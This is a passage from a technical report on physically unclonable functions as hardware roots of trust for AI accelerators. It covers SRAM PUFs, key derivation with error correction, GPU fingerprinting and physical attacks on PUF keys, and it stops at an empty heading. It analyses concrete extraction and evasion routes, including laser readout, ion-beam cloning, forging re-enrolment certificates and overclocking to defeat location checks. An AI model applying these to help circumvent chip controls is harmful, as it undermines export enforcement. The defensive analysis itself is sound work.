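In most cells the imbalance is large enough that the cell starts with the same value every time. In a nearly balanced cell, electrical noise determines the starting value. *SRAM-Based PUF Reliability Prediction Using Cell-Imbalance Characterization in the State Space Diagram* (2024) measured how often each cell started at 1 and found that most did so almost always or almost never. Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, tested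 16 microcontrollers and found that 85.9% of cells started with the same value 1,000 times in a row.

The cells slowly become less stable with use. A transistor's threshold voltage rises while it is switched on. In a cell that keeps its start-up value, the transistor that stays on is the one that switched on first at power-up, so its advantage shrinks. After two years and about 11 million power-ups per chip, the share of stable cells had fallen to 83.7%.

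While the chip is off, the pattern exists only as small differences between transistors, so an attacker has no programmed fuses to image. But at start-up the memory contains the pattern in ordinary digital form. Any program or instrument that can read those cells before they are overwritten obtains the response, so the designer has to reserve the cells for the root of trust.

### A race between two paths

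An arbiter PUF, first described in 2004, measures delays instead of start-up values. A signal enters two parallel paths at the same moment and passes through a series of stages. At each stage, one bit of the challenge determines whether the paths cross. A circuit at the end, the arbiter, outputs 1 if the signal on the upper path arrives first and 0 otherwise. The output depends on the challenge and on the delays in that chip.

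With 64 stages there are 2⁶⁴ possible challenges, about 18 billion billion. An SRAM PUF has only as many challenges as it has memory addresses. *DUFT* (Imam, Zafar and Munir, 2026) gives the usual range as 2¹⁰ to 2³⁰, few enough for an attacker with access to read every response. Researchers call PUFs with few challenges "weak" and those with very many "strong". These names are misleading because they don't describe the level of security. The ISO/IEC standard uses "confined" and "extensive" instead.

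A confined PUF supplies a key. Its response stays inside the chip, which corrects errors in the response, computes the key from it and uses the key like any other. An extensive PUF can authenticate a device without a key. Before sale, the manufacturer records many challenges and their responses in a secret database. A verifier later sends the device one of these challenges and compares its response with the record. The verifier never reuses a challenge, in case an eavesdropper recorded the response.

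The weakness of the arbiter PUF is that all 2⁶⁴ responses come from a small number of delays. If the delays along each path simply add up, the gap between the two arrivals is

Δ = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + s₆₅w₆₅

where the challenge sets each s to +1 or −1, and each w is a fixed number that depends on the chip's delays. Anyone who works out the 65 values of w accurately enough can predict almost every response. Gassend and colleagues recognised this danger in 2002. They measured all 4,096 paths through a simpler 12-stage circuit and found that adding up the delays predicted each step to within about the noise of the measurements. They proposed circuits in which the delays interact, to make prediction harder.

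SRAM cells are largely independent, so reading some of them reveals little about the others. That makes them better suited to keys.

### Four measures of quality

Suppose that a chip gives an n-bit response r at enrolment, when the manufacturer first records it, and r′ at a later reading. Let D(x, y) be the number of positions at which two responses differ. The within-chip distance, which measures noise, is

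D(r, r′) / n

The between-chip distance compares the responses rᵢ and rⱼ of two different chips:

D(rᵢ, rⱼ) / n

Bias is the share of ones in a response. Min-entropy measures how hard a bit is to guess. If a given cell starts at 0 in a fraction p₀ of chips and at 1 in a fraction p₁, its min-entropy is

H = −log₂ max(p₀, p₁)

A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has a min-entropy of 1, and a bit with the same value on every chip has none.

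The table combines results from Wang and colleagues with those from *Comparative analysis of SRAM memories used as PUF primitives*, in which Schrijen and van der Leest tested seven types of memory at 20 °C. Schrijen and van der Leest's figures are the range of averages across the seven types.

| Measure | Ideal | Wang and colleagues | Schrijen and van der Leest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-chip distance | 0% | 2.5% at first, 3.0% after two years | 2.8–4.8% |
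| Between-chip distance | 50% | 46.8% | 45.1–50.0% |
| Bias (share of ones) | 50% | 62.7% | 42.1–53.5% |
| Min-entropy per bit | 1 | 0.65 | Not reported |

Chips are easy to tell apart at these values. Wang and colleagues read 8,192 cells per chip. About 200 cells changed between readings of one new chip, and about 3,800 differed between two chips.

Producing a secret key is harder because the bits are partly predictable. At 0.65 bits per cell, a 256-bit key needs at least 394 cells, and error correction increases the number. Most of the loss in this sample comes from bias. If every cell independently had a 62.7% chance of starting at 1, two chips would differ at

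2 × 0.627 × 0.373 ≈ 46.8%

of positions, exactly the distance that the researchers measured.

Min-entropy is hard to estimate from a few chips, because chance agreement between the chips makes their cells look more predictable than they are. In *PUF for the Commons* (2023), the estimate settled at about 0.75 bits only after more than 125 devices were included.

None of the four measures detects a relationship between cells on the same chip. If the cells came in matching pairs, a PUF could score perfectly on all four and still contain only half the secret information it seemed to. Schrijen and van der Leest looked for such patterns by trying to compress the responses. Four of the seven memory types did not compress at all, and the worst compressed by less than 2%. But a compression program finds only some kinds of pattern. The testing standard, ISO/IEC (2022), also calls for inspecting the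 reasoning behind a PUF's design.

Temperature affects the noise far more than supply voltage does. At −40 °C, the average within-chip distance rose to between 6.0% and 14.8%, depending on the memory, and one chip reached 20.5% at 80 °C. Changing the supply voltage by 10% in either direction made almost no difference.

Both research groups worked for Intrinsic-ID, which sold SRAM PUFs. Their measurements are detailed but come from old or simple chips. Schrijen and van der Leest tested manufacturing processes from 180 down to 65 nanometres, far coarser than those used for current accelerators. By 2019 the company offered its PUF on processes down to 7 nanometres, but outsiders cannot infer from its availability how noisy or biased the cells are.

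### Serial numbers, fused keys and key derivation functions

A PUF is easy to confuse with other ways of giving a chip its own number or key.

| | Source of the value | Secret? | What the unpowered chip contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number | The manufacturer assigns it | No | The number, usually in fuses |
| Random fused key | A random number generator | Yes | The key |
| Key derivation function (KDF) | A calculation on another secret | Yes, if the input is | The algorithm, and perhaps the input |
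| PUF that supplies a key | Manufacturing variation | Yes | Small physical differences |

A serial number identifies a chip but does not authenticate it, since anyone who has seen the number can repeat it. The same is true of a PUF response that the manufacturer publishes.

A random key stored in fuses can be as unique and as hard to guess as a PUF key. The PUF's advantage is that the key is absent while the power is off. Once the chip is running and has computed the key, an attacker who can probe its registers or take over its firmware can attack either kind of key in the same way. The signatures also look the same, so a verifier cannot tell from an attestation whether the key came from a PUF.

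A key derivation function (KDF) is an algorithm that computes one or more keys from a secret. Given the same input, it produces the same output on any chip, whereas a physically unclonable function (PUF) gives a different response on every chip. Designers often use a PUF to supply a root key and a KDF to compute separate signing and encryption keys from it.

### Is a GPU fingerprint a PUF?

Researchers have also looked for PUFs in hardware not designed for the purpose. Li and Merchant (2026), in *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI*, survey 37 of these "software PUFs", which need no changes to the chip and could therefore work on accelerators already in use. One of them, G-PUF, overclocks a GPU until its matrix multiplications produce errors, and uses the errors as the response. Its within-chip distance was 9.9% and its between-chip distance 55.6%. A between-chip average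 that far above 50% is possible only in a small sample, of at most eight chips if it covers every pair.

*DRAWNAPART* (2022) showed that a website could help identify a visitor's device by timing the GPU's execution units, which differ slightly in speed. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), Tee and Happel want to use such differences to check where a chip is without relying on a key that its owner might extract. Happel works at TamperSec, which is developing sensor enclosures for AI hardware.

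One method fingerprints a GPU by having threads on all its processing blocks race to increase a shared counter, with each thread recording the value it finds. The order in which the threads reach the counter varies between GPUs. A seed number determines which threads take part and how long each waits, so it acts as the challenge. Before a GPU is sold, a trusted party records its fingerprints for many seeds. A server later sends the GPU one of those seeds, compares the returned fingerprint with the recorded one, and times the reply to limit how far away the GPU can be.

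Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s and ran the function ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds. They used eight of the ten runs as the registered record and matched the other two to the closest registered fingerprint. They identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time when they used the better match from a pair of runs. In a separate test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

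These results show that the 24 GPUs differed measurably, that each was fairly consistent over a few runs, and that the response depends on the challenge, but not that the method would work on a large fleet. The test always matched a fingerprint to one of the 24 registered GPUs, so it did not measure how often a verifier would accept the wrong GPU as the one it expected. That error rate matters because a smuggler with a large stock could search it for the GPU that most resembles the missing one. Twenty-four GPUs form only 276 pairs, so even if none of those pairs were easy to confuse, about one pair in 100 in a larger population might be.

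The fingerprint's stability is also untested. Tee and Happel list transport, power cycling, temperature and ageing as conditions that still need study. Nvidia does not publish enough about its chips to predict what would work, so they developed the function by trial and error. As a result, the physical cause of the differences between GPUs is unclear. If each GPU stayed in one server throughout the test, part of its fingerprint might come from the server's cooling or settings.

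The function takes about 2.9 seconds, which is a serious problem for measuring distance. By the earlier location-check formula, each millisecond of delay corresponds to 100 km. An owner who made the function run 1% faster, perhaps by overclocking the GPU, would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel recognise that a faster version would defeat the check, but they did not test how much faster an attacker could make it.

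No one has tested whether an attacker could simulate a GPU well enough to answer new seeds. Recording answers in advance would cover few of the possible seeds if they come from a large enough range, since one GPU could work through only about 11 million a year. But the order of the race may depend on a modest number of internal delays, as in the arbiter PUF, and an owner trying to estimate those delays could run the function any number of times. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different functions and keeping some in reserve, so that an attacker who has learned to simulate one may still fail the next.

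The verifier also has to record every seed before sale. Registering enough seeds for one check a day for three years, with eight runs per seed, would take about seven hours per GPU. A fingerprint identifies the GPU but not the firmware it is running, so the chip would still need a secret identity key for attestation.

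## Deriving a key from a PUF at power-up

The PUF supplies a secret from which a KDF computes the keys, though manufacturers often describe the keys as derived from the PUF. One wrong bit in the KDF's input gives a completely different key, so the chip must correct the noise in the PUF's response before running the KDF.

The usual tool for this is a fuzzy extractor, which *Fuzzy Extractors* (Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2008) defines as a pair of procedures. The first takes an initial reading w and produces a key and some helper data. The second takes a later reading w′ and the helper data, and returns the same key as long as w and w′ differ in at most t positions. The key must also look almost perfectly random to someone who has read the helper data. The chip can therefore keep its helper data in ordinary flash memory, even though the owner can read it.

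### Enrolment and reconstruction

Many designs use the code-offset construction, which relies on an error-correcting code. Such a code is a set of bit strings, called codewords, that differ from one another in enough places that a codeword with a few flipped bits is still closer to the original than to any other codeword. The simplest is the repetition code, which has two codewords, all zeros and all ones.

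At enrolment, in the factory:

1. The chip reads its PUF cells and obtains w.
2. It picks a codeword c at random.
3. It stores h = w ⊕ c as helper data and discards w and c. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ.

At each later power-up:

1. The chip reads the cells again and obtains w′.
2. It computes w′ ⊕ h, which equals c except where a cell has changed.
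3. It decodes the result to the nearest codeword, c.
4. It computes c ⊕ h, which is w, and hashes w to obtain a root key.

If five cells read 10110 at enrolment and the chip picks 11111 as its codeword, the helper data is their XOR, 01001. If the third cell later flips, the chip reads 10010. XORing this reading with the helper data gives 11011, which a majority vote corrects to 11111. XORing 11111 with the helper data then recovers the original 10110.

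The hash condenses a long, partly predictable string into a short key. *Fuzzy Extractors* proves how much a designer can safely extract, but under that proof, producing a key within 2⁻⁶⁴ of perfect randomness means losing 126 bits of min-entropy. Delvaux, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Fuzzy Extraction of PUF-Induced Secrets*, note that designers usually avoid this loss by assuming that an ordinary cryptographic hash behaves like a random function.

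The manufacturer can compute the helper data on the chip or outside it. Computing it outside saves circuitry, according to *Helper Data Algorithms for PUF-Based Key Generation* (Delvaux, Gu and colleagues, 2015), but the chip then needs an interface that reveals the raw response, and the manufacturer must permanently disable that interface after enrolment. The paper also recommends reading each cell several times at enrolment and recording its most common value to reduce later errors.

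### How often the key comes out wrong

Suppose that each cell has a 5% chance of reading wrongly and that a designer uses 15 cells for each bit of a 256-bit key, or 3,840 cells in all. The majority vote fails if at least eight of the 15 cells are wrong, which happens with probability

p = Σ C(15, i) · 0.05ⁱ · 0.95¹⁵⁻ⁱ ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁷

where the sum runs from i = 8 to 15 and C(15, i) is the number of ways to choose i cells from 15. All 256 votes must succeed, so a boot fails about once in 21,000. If an operator restarts a fleet of 100,000 chips, about five of them will compute the wrong key.

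Delvaux and colleagues warn against assuming that every cell is equally noisy. If that were true, a second reading would fix most failures. But a chip with several nearly balanced cells in one group will fail repeatedly, so the same few chips may account for most of a fleet's failures.

A manufacturer can test for unstable cells at enrolment and leave them out. This makes the key more reliable, but Delvaux and colleagues found that it also increases any bias in the PUF, because cells with the rarer value tend to be less stable.

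### What the helper data gives away

For each group of 15 cells, an attacker who has the helper data knows that w is either h or h with every bit flipped. If both are equally likely, the group contributes one full bit of secrecy to the key.

More generally, a code with 2ᵏ codewords of n bits each can reveal at most n − k bits. *Fuzzy Extractors* proves that if w has min-entropy m, the min-entropy that remains after an attacker reads the helper data is at least

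m − (n − k)

One group in the example has n = 15 and k = 1. Perfect cells would give m = 15, leaving 15 − 14 = 1 bit of min-entropy. At 0.9 bits of min-entropy per cell, the bound is 13.5 − 14 = −0.5, so it doesn't guarantee that any min-entropy remains.

The attacker does not necessarily know the key in that case, because the bound assumes the worst. In their 2015 overview, Delvaux and colleagues derived the exact loss for a repetition code when bias is the only flaw. The attacker's best strategy is to pick whichever candidate has more of the commoner value. At 0.9 bits per cell, the commoner value appears 53.6% of the time, and this strategy finds the right candidate 61% of the time. The remaining min-entropy is

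−log₂ 0.61 ≈ 0.71

bits per group, or about 182 bits for the key. Using about 5,400 cells instead of 3,840 would bring it back to 256.

A stronger bias lowers the key's min-entropy much more. In the microcontrollers that Wang and colleagues tested, 62.7% of cells started at 1. With that bias, the attacker would pick the right candidate 85% of the time, and the 256-bit key would have only about 62 bits of min-entropy. Correlations between neighbouring cells could lower this further. Delvaux and colleagues extended the analysis to such correlations in 2016 and criticised theoretical work for usually ignoring them.

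### Stronger codes

Repetition is a wasteful way to correct errors. BCH codes protect many bits together, so that spare capacity in one part of the response can make up for errors in another. Delvaux and colleagues compared several at an error rate of 5%. One of them uses 1,023 cells, encodes 348 bits and corrects up to 87 errors. On average 51 cells would be wrong, and more than 87 would be wrong about once in 1.1 million boots. At 0.9 bits per cell, the bound becomes

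0.9 × 1,023 − (1,023 − 348) ≈ 246 bits

With about a quarter of the cells, the chip would fail one-fiftieth as often and have a guaranteed min-entropy close to 256 bits. The guarantee depends on the estimate of 0.9 bits per cell. At the 0.65 bits that Wang and colleagues measured, the bound is again negative.

A long BCH code also fails abruptly when the error rate exceeds the design value. The table compares the two codes as cells become noisier.

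| Cells that read wrongly | Where such a rate occurred | Failed boots, 15-fold repetition | Failed boots, BCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Microcontrollers after two years of testing | 1 in 1.1 million | Practically none |
| 5% | The example above | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 10% | Within the range of averages at −40 °C | 1 in 117 | About 94% |
| 14.8% | The noisiest type of memory at −40 °C | About 13% | Nearly all |

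A data centre will often restart its chips while they are hot, though it will not start them at −40 °C. At the 20.5% bit error rate that Schrijen and van der Leest measured on one chip at 80 °C, even the repetition code would fail in about seven boots out of ten. The designer therefore has to choose a code that works on the worst chip the factory intends to sell, at the worst temperature at which it may start.

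Concatenated codes apply a repetition code first and a stronger code to the results. *PUFKY*, by Maes, Van Herrewege and Verbauwhede, describes a complete key generator built this way on an inexpensive FPGA. The generator's PUF compares the speeds of many loops of logic gates, as Suh and Devadas proposed in 2007. Maes and colleagues tested the chip at about 10 °C and about 80 °C, then added a safety margin and designed for an error rate of 13%.

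The generator reads 2,226 bits in groups of seven. A majority vote within each group reduces the error rate from 13% to about 0.7%, so on average two or three of the 318 results are wrong. A BCH code then corrects up to 17 errors in these results. Maes and colleagues put the failure rate below one in a billion, so if 100,000 chips each restarted 10,000 times, at most about one failure would be expected in total. Repetition alone would need 57 bits of PUF output for each key bit, or 7,296 for the same 128-bit key.

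*PUFKY* has much less room for error in its security. Its 2,226 PUF bits contain an estimated 2,180.4 bits of entropy, and the helper data could reveal 2,052 of them, which leaves 128.4 bits for a 128-bit key. If the PUF had one percentage point less entropy than estimated, the remaining entropy would fall by 22 bits. Maes and colleagues also used average entropy instead of min-entropy, and acknowledge that a design with proven security would need more PUF bits.

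### Removing bias

Stronger codes cannot make a heavily biased PUF secure. *Secure Key Generation from Biased PUFs* (Maes, van der Leest and colleagues) examines a generator that combines repetition with another code and includes a reserve of 52 bits of entropy. The generator remained secure only if between 41.8% and 58.2% of the cells started at 1. The microcontrollers in which 62.7% of cells started at 1 would fall outside that range. A larger reserve helps less as bias grows.

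Their alternative is to remove the bias before applying the code, using a method that John von Neumann devised for biased coins. The chip takes cells in pairs, discards 00 and 11, and keeps the first bit of 01 and 10. If a cell starts at 1 with probability q, the two remaining pairs have probabilities

(1 − q)q and q(1 − q)

which are equal, so the bits that remain are unbiased. The chip records which pairs it kept as additional helper data.

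When 30% of cells start at 1, this method needs 5,334 cells to produce 1,000 unbiased bits reliably. Keeping both bits of each useful pair, and matching the repetition code to the pairs, reduces this to 2,794. Reconsidering the discarded pairs in groups of four lowers the overhead to about 1.5 cells per bit.

For the microcontrollers with 62.7% ones, the basic method would need about 4,400 cells, or only about half a kilobyte of SRAM, to produce the BCH code's 1,023 bits, before any margin for chance variation. The proof that no secrecy leaks applies to cells that are biased but independent, so it does not cover dependence between cells.

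### From the root key to the firmware and identity keys

A PUF gives every chip a different secret that nobody can choose in advance. This suits a device identity key but not a firmware decryption key, because chips that run the same encrypted image need the same key. The manufacturer therefore chooses the firmware key and wraps it separately for each chip, which means encrypting it under a key derived from that chip's PUF. Anyone may read or copy the wrapped key, but only that chip can decrypt it.

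A complete boot could then proceed as follows:

1. The root of trust reads the PUF cells that the designer has reserved for it, before any other circuit can write to them.
2. It fetches the helper data, corrects the response and hashes it to obtain the root key.
3. A KDF computes two separate values from the root key, a wrapping key and a seed for the identity key. Someone who learns one of them cannot compute the other.
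4. The root of trust unwraps the firmware key. An integrity check on the wrapped key fails if the PUF has produced the wrong root key.
5. It decrypts the firmware and checks the manufacturer's signature, as in any secure boot.
6. It computes the device identity key from the seed. The manufacturer certified the matching public key at enrolment.
7. It erases the PUF response and the root key from working memory, and blocks access to the PUF until the next reset.

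The whole process is quick. The *PUFKY* generator takes 5.6 milliseconds to produce its key, most of it spent reading the PUF.

After step 7, the chip still needs its identity key to answer attestation challenges, so it must either keep the key in a register or repeat the derivation each time. An attacker could try to freeze the chip while the key is present, as in the Chypnosis experiments.

A PUF also complicates zeroization. The chip can erase the keys in its working memory, but the PUF produces the same response at the next power-up. Erasing the helper data stops the chip from reconstructing the keys only until someone restores that data, and the owner may have kept a copy. A designer could solve this by having the KDF combine the PUF secret with a second secret in battery-backed memory. A tamper alarm could then erase the second secret and make the old keys unrecoverable, though the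 battery would bring back the problems with shipping and storage.

### PUFs in commercial chips

Microchip sells chips that work broadly this way. Microchip's *SRAM Physically Unclonable Function (SRAM-PUF)* describes a design that uses technology licensed from Intrinsic-ID, whose researchers produced many of the measurements in the previous section. The chip's controller can extract two master keys from the PUF. One wraps the keys that protect a customer's design, and the other encrypts and authenticates data in a secure area of non-volatile memory. Customers can store their own keys in that area but do not use the PUF directly.

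Microchip also documents a separate PUF controller that other parts of a chip can use. At enrolment, the controller generates an "activation code", which serves as helper data. It later combines this code with the start-up values of SRAM to rebuild a root key, which it uses to derive or wrap other keys. Because nobody has to program a root key in the factory, an insider has one fewer opportunity to copy it.

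The company says the controller rebuilds the same key "under all environmental circumstances". Its description gives no failure rate, so a designer could not use it to estimate how many chips in a large fleet would fail to start. Microchip's products show that PUF-based keys are practical in mass-produced hardware, but they provide little evidence of how well the method would work on a large, hot processor made with a newer process.

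### Using a PUF with DICE and Caliptra

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium. It makes a chip's keys depend on its firmware. The chip starts with a unique device secret (UDS) and combines it with a hash of the first piece of code that an update can change:

CDI = HMAC(UDS, hash of code)

The chip uses HMAC, a hash function that takes a secret key, to compute a compound device identifier (CDI) from the unique device secret (UDS) and the first layer of software. Each layer then repeats the calculation for the next. If someone alters the code, the CDI changes, and so do all the keys the chip computes from it. An attacker who takes over one layer should not learn the UDS, because the chip passes on only the CDI.

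DICE works the same way whether the UDS is stored in fuses or recovered with a PUF. *Hardware-Rooted Device Identity for IoT* (Sisinni, Ferro and colleagues, 2026) describes a PUF-based version built into the permanent start-up code of a small processor running on an FPGA. In this design, the UDS is a random value that the chip generates at enrolment, not a secret derived from the PUF. The chip encodes the UDS with a repetition code and XORs the result with the PUF response to produce helper data. Later it uses the PUF to recover the UDS, and a KDF turns the UDS into the key that identifies the device.

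The chip sends the manufacturer its public key and the helper data, and receives a certificate. The manufacturer never sees the UDS. At each boot, the chip compares its public key with the one in the certificate and halts if they differ, so a PUF error cannot change the chip's identity unnoticed. Before ordinary software starts, the start-up code erases its intermediate values and blocks access to the PUF.

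The prototype recovered a 512-bit key one million times without a failure, which suggests a true failure rate below about three in a million under the same conditions. The change added less than 1% to boot time. The evidence about temperature is weaker because it comes from earlier tests of a similar PUF on three boards between 10 and 50 °C.

The security claims also do not cover the kind of owner that concerns AI regulators. Sisinni and colleagues assume that an attacker can tap signals outside the package but cannot tamper with the silicon. Their results show that DICE and a PUF work together and start reliably, but not that the combination would resist someone who opens the package.

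Caliptra, the open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, derives identities using a DICE-style scheme. Sisinni and colleagues contrast their design with Caliptra because Caliptra relies on secrets stored inside its own block. A chip designer could replace such a stored secret with one that a PUF reconstructs and leave the later steps unchanged. A more cautious option is to keep the secret in fuses but wrap it under a PUF key. Someone who imaged the fuses, as IOActive did on the RP2350, would see only an encrypted value.

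### Ageing and re-enrolment

The initial factory reading remains the reference for the life of the chip, so errors accumulate as the transistors age. A design that tolerates a 5% error rate would easily handle the rise from 2.5% to 3.0% that Wang and colleagues measured over two years, and an accelerator used for three years may never need new helper data. But the margin has to cover ageing and temperature together, and the hardest case is an old chip that restarts hot.

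A chip can refresh its helper data while it can still correct the errors. If the chip derives its key by hashing w, a new reading gives a new key, and the manufacturer has to certify a new identity. If the PUF masks a random secret, as in the prototype by Sisinni and colleagues, the chip can keep the same key by recovering the secret and masking it again with a fresh reading.

Each refresh produces another set of helper data, and an attacker may collect them all. *Reusable Fuzzy Extractors for Low-Entropy Distributions* (Canetti, Fuller and colleagues, 2016) presents a fuzzy extractor designed to remain secure in this situation. Results for the ordinary code-offset construction are mixed. In their work on biased PUFs, Maes and colleagues cite a proof that many enrolments reveal no more than a single enrolment does. But in 2016 Delvaux and colleagues refuted a similar claim for a protocol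 in which devices repeatedly publish fresh helper data.

With the usual codes, an attacker can compare sets of helper data to learn which cells changed between readings. In a biased PUF, the unstable cells are more likely to hold the rarer value, so this information helps the attacker guess the response. Von Neumann's method has a further weakness because noise changes which pairs the chip keeps each time. Maes and colleagues offer a variant that is safe to repeat, but it needs a stronger code.

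Re-enrolment can also replace an identity whose certificate has expired or whose key has leaked. Sisinni and colleagues cite the manufacturers of German medical network devices, who wanted to replace the devices when their five-year certificates ran out. The Chaos Computer Club, a group of security researchers, showed that a software change would be enough, which avoided a cost of about €400 million. In the prototype, the manufacturer sends special firmware that makes the chip generate a new UDS and request a new certificate. The chip proves its identity with its current key.

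That procedure is risky if the owner has extracted the current key. The owner could use the extracted key on an ordinary computer to request a certificate for a new key they chose, which might never have been inside a chip. Sisinni and colleagues leave it to the manufacturer to give the special firmware only to legitimate customers, but the manufacturer may mistake a smuggler for one. For an accelerator that enforces rules on its owner, the issuer would need other evidence that the request comes from an intact chip, such as a physical inspection.

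The owner can also force the prototype to repeat enrolment by deleting the certificate and helper data, which it keeps on a removable memory card. This does not reveal the old key, but it lets the owner present a chip without an identity and request a new identity for it.

### Do AI accelerators use PUFs?

It is unclear whether any current data-centre AI accelerator derives its keys from a PUF. Nvidia's white paper on its Hopper and Blackwell chips describes a fused identity key and does not mention a PUF. This is only weak evidence that the chips don't use one, since Nvidia discloses little about how they protect keys. Other manufacturers may also disclose little, and customers could not tell from an attestation whether a chip's keys come from a PUF.

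Accelerators could use this method, since they contain plenty of SRAM and Intrinsic-ID offered its PUF on 7-nanometre processes by 2019. A manufacturer would need to measure how noisy the cells in its own chips are on a hot restart, how biased they are and how they age. If a designer assumed 5% errors and 0.9 bits of min-entropy without measuring, the chips could fail to start, or the keys could be much weaker than their length suggests.

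## Attacks on PUF keys, and PUFs that fail when the enclosure is opened

The usual argument for a PUF is that nobody can steal a key the chip never stores. This assumes that no key exists while the power is off, that reading the PUF destroys it, and that the running chip exposes the key only briefly. *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*, by Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues, reviewed the evidence after NXP and Microsemi had both chosen SRAM PUFs for early products. It found that vendors valued PUFs for revealing tampering and resisting physical readout, but that SRAM PUFs did neither well.

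### No key while the power is off

A PUF only forces an accelerator's owner to attack the chip while it is powered. An unpowered chip contains no PUF key for a laboratory to image, but the owner can switch it on at any time. Attacking a powered chip is harder, because the chip can run its sensors and a mistake may destroy it.

### Reading an SRAM PUF without destroying it

Attackers can read an SRAM PUF without destroying it. Helfmeier and colleagues report that removing up to 99% of a chip's thickness does not change the response. They also used an infrared laser to scan a microcontroller made on a 180-nanometre process and recovered its start-up values.

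In *Invasive PUF Analysis*, Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues (2013) used the same kind of laser readout on two older microcontrollers. They read about 500 bytes of SRAM from one and about 900 bytes from the other, each in a single scan. Either amount is enough for a PUF key, since the 15-fold repetition code in the last section used 480 bytes.

These results do not carry over directly to an accelerator. A memory cell on a 180-nanometre process is typically more than 200 times the area of one on TSMC's 5-nanometre process, so the laser could distinguish neighbouring cells much more easily. The technique also works best on a chip that draws a low, steady current, but a large processor leaks a lot of current even when idle. A root of trust that overwrites its PUF cells soon after reading them gives an attacker less time to scan them.

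Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) made a physical copy of an SRAM PUF by editing a second chip's memory with a focused ion beam until it gave the same response as the first. Nedospasov and colleagues add that the edited memory still worked normally. Although no factory can control transistors precisely enough to manufacture such a copy, a laboratory can alter them afterwards.

The physical copy is a limited threat. About half of the 1,023 cells in the BCH code described earlier would differ between two chips. The code would correct at most 87 of them, so an attacker would have to edit more than 400. An attacker needs only the key to forge attestations, so a physical copy is useful mainly for running firmware encrypted for one accelerator on a second one.

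The stability that manufacturers value in SRAM PUFs also lets them survive tampering. Helfmeier and colleagues point out that a PUF designed to give the same response despite heat, cold and aging will also give the same response after an attack. Error correction makes this worse, because if an attack flips 20 of the 1,023 cells, the code will usually correct those flips along with the noise, and the chip will start normally.

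### A key that exists only briefly

The chip needs only milliseconds to rebuild the key, and a careful design erases it soon after use, but the same key is rebuilt at every start-up and the owner can restart the chip as often as they like. If an instrument could capture one bit of a 256-bit key per start-up, an owner who restarted the chip once a minute could read the whole key in a little over four hours. An attacker who froze the chip at the right moment, as in the Chypnosis experiments, would not need the repeated restarts.

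An attacker who reads the key from a register or a bus does not touch the PUF cells, so the PUF does not change. An attacker who wants the firmware may not even need the key, because they can record the firmware once the chip has decrypted it. Helfmeier and colleagues concluded that against someone able to probe the die, a PUF adds "only a layer of obfuscation".

That conclusion is slightly too strong for a device identity key. A chip has to reveal its firmware to its own processor, but it can sign attestations without sending the private key across a shared bus. The attacker then has to find the signing circuit, which is harder than tapping a bus, although the PUF does not hide that circuit.

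### Helper data that the owner can change

The owner can often both read and rewrite the helper data. Changing a bit of helper data affects reconstruction in the same way as a flipped PUF cell. The owner may therefore learn something about the response or the key by altering the helper data and checking whether the chip still starts, depending on the error-correcting code and how the chip reacts to errors.

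*Read-Proof Hardware from Protective Coatings* (Tuyls, Schrijen and colleagues, 2006) describes how to prevent this with signatures. The manufacturer signs the helper data at enrolment, and the chip checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. After rebuilding its private key, the chip computes the matching public key and checks it against a second signature. If either check fails, the chip shuts down permanently.

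Permanent shutdown is reasonable when the signature on the helper data is wrong, because noise in the PUF cannot cause that. It is too harsh when the rebuilt key is wrong, because noise would then permanently disable about five chips in the earlier example's fleet at every restart. Allowing another attempt in that case helps an attacker little, provided the chip has already confirmed that the helper data is genuine.

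The signature check is also vulnerable to the glitching attacks that defeat secure boot. If the manufacturer refreshes the helper data, the chip needs rollback protection as well.

### What an SRAM PUF still protects

An SRAM PUF protects a key from anyone who can only inspect a powered-off chip, including a laboratory that takes the die apart layer by layer. It does not protect the key while the chip is running, or any other circuit on the die. *Feasibly clonable functions* (2013) concluded that an SRAM PUF is only marginally more secure than ordinary permanent memory, because standard equipment for analysing faulty chips can recover the PUF's full response.

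Whether the improvement is marginal depends on the attacker's existing capabilities. Replacing fuses with a PUF barely hinders a laboratory equipped for laser readout, but it defeats the method of one that relies on imaging fuses because it cannot keep a thinned chip running.

Helfmeier and colleagues argued that a PUF's response should depend on whether the device is intact, so that physical interference changes the key. An SRAM PUF cannot meet this requirement because its response comes from a few transistors that an attacker can leave undisturbed. An enclosure PUF takes its response from the protective cover, which an attacker has to damage to get in.

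### A coating that supplies the key

Tuyls and colleagues, at Philips, applied this idea to a single chip. They sprayed it with a hard mineral coating that contained randomly placed particles of two titanium compounds. The particles make the coating opaque to light from infrared to ultraviolet and make its capacitance vary from place to place. The chip's top metal layer held 31 small sensors to measure this variation, including one used as a reference to correct for temperature and voltage.

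Each of the other 30 sensors supplied three bits, for a 90-bit response. Across 36 chips, repeated readings of the same chip differed in fewer than four bits, while readings of two different chips differed in about 45. Error correction would reduce the 90 bits to a key of at most about 66 bits. A 128-bit key would need a 174-bit response, which would take 58 sensors.

The researchers then used a focused ion beam to cut two pits in the coating, each 100 micrometres square and a quarter of the coating's depth. This changed 14 of the response's 90 bits. The code was designed to correct only four, so the chip could no longer rebuild its key. A deeper pit, only 15 micrometres square, changed the sensor beneath it almost as much.

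That stops the chip from using the key, but an attacker might still work it out. Tuyls and colleagues estimated that an attacker who made a pit and then managed to record the damaged measurement from inside the chip would have about 2⁵¹ candidates left for a 128-bit key. One accelerator testing ten billion keys a second would get through them in under three days. By the same formula, about 146 sensors would raise the number of candidates to 2¹²⁸, if a pit still damaged the same share of the sensors.

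The coating also covered only the front of the chip. Tuyls and colleagues left protection of the back as an open question, and laser attacks on a flip-chip accelerator would start from the back.

### A cover that supplies the key

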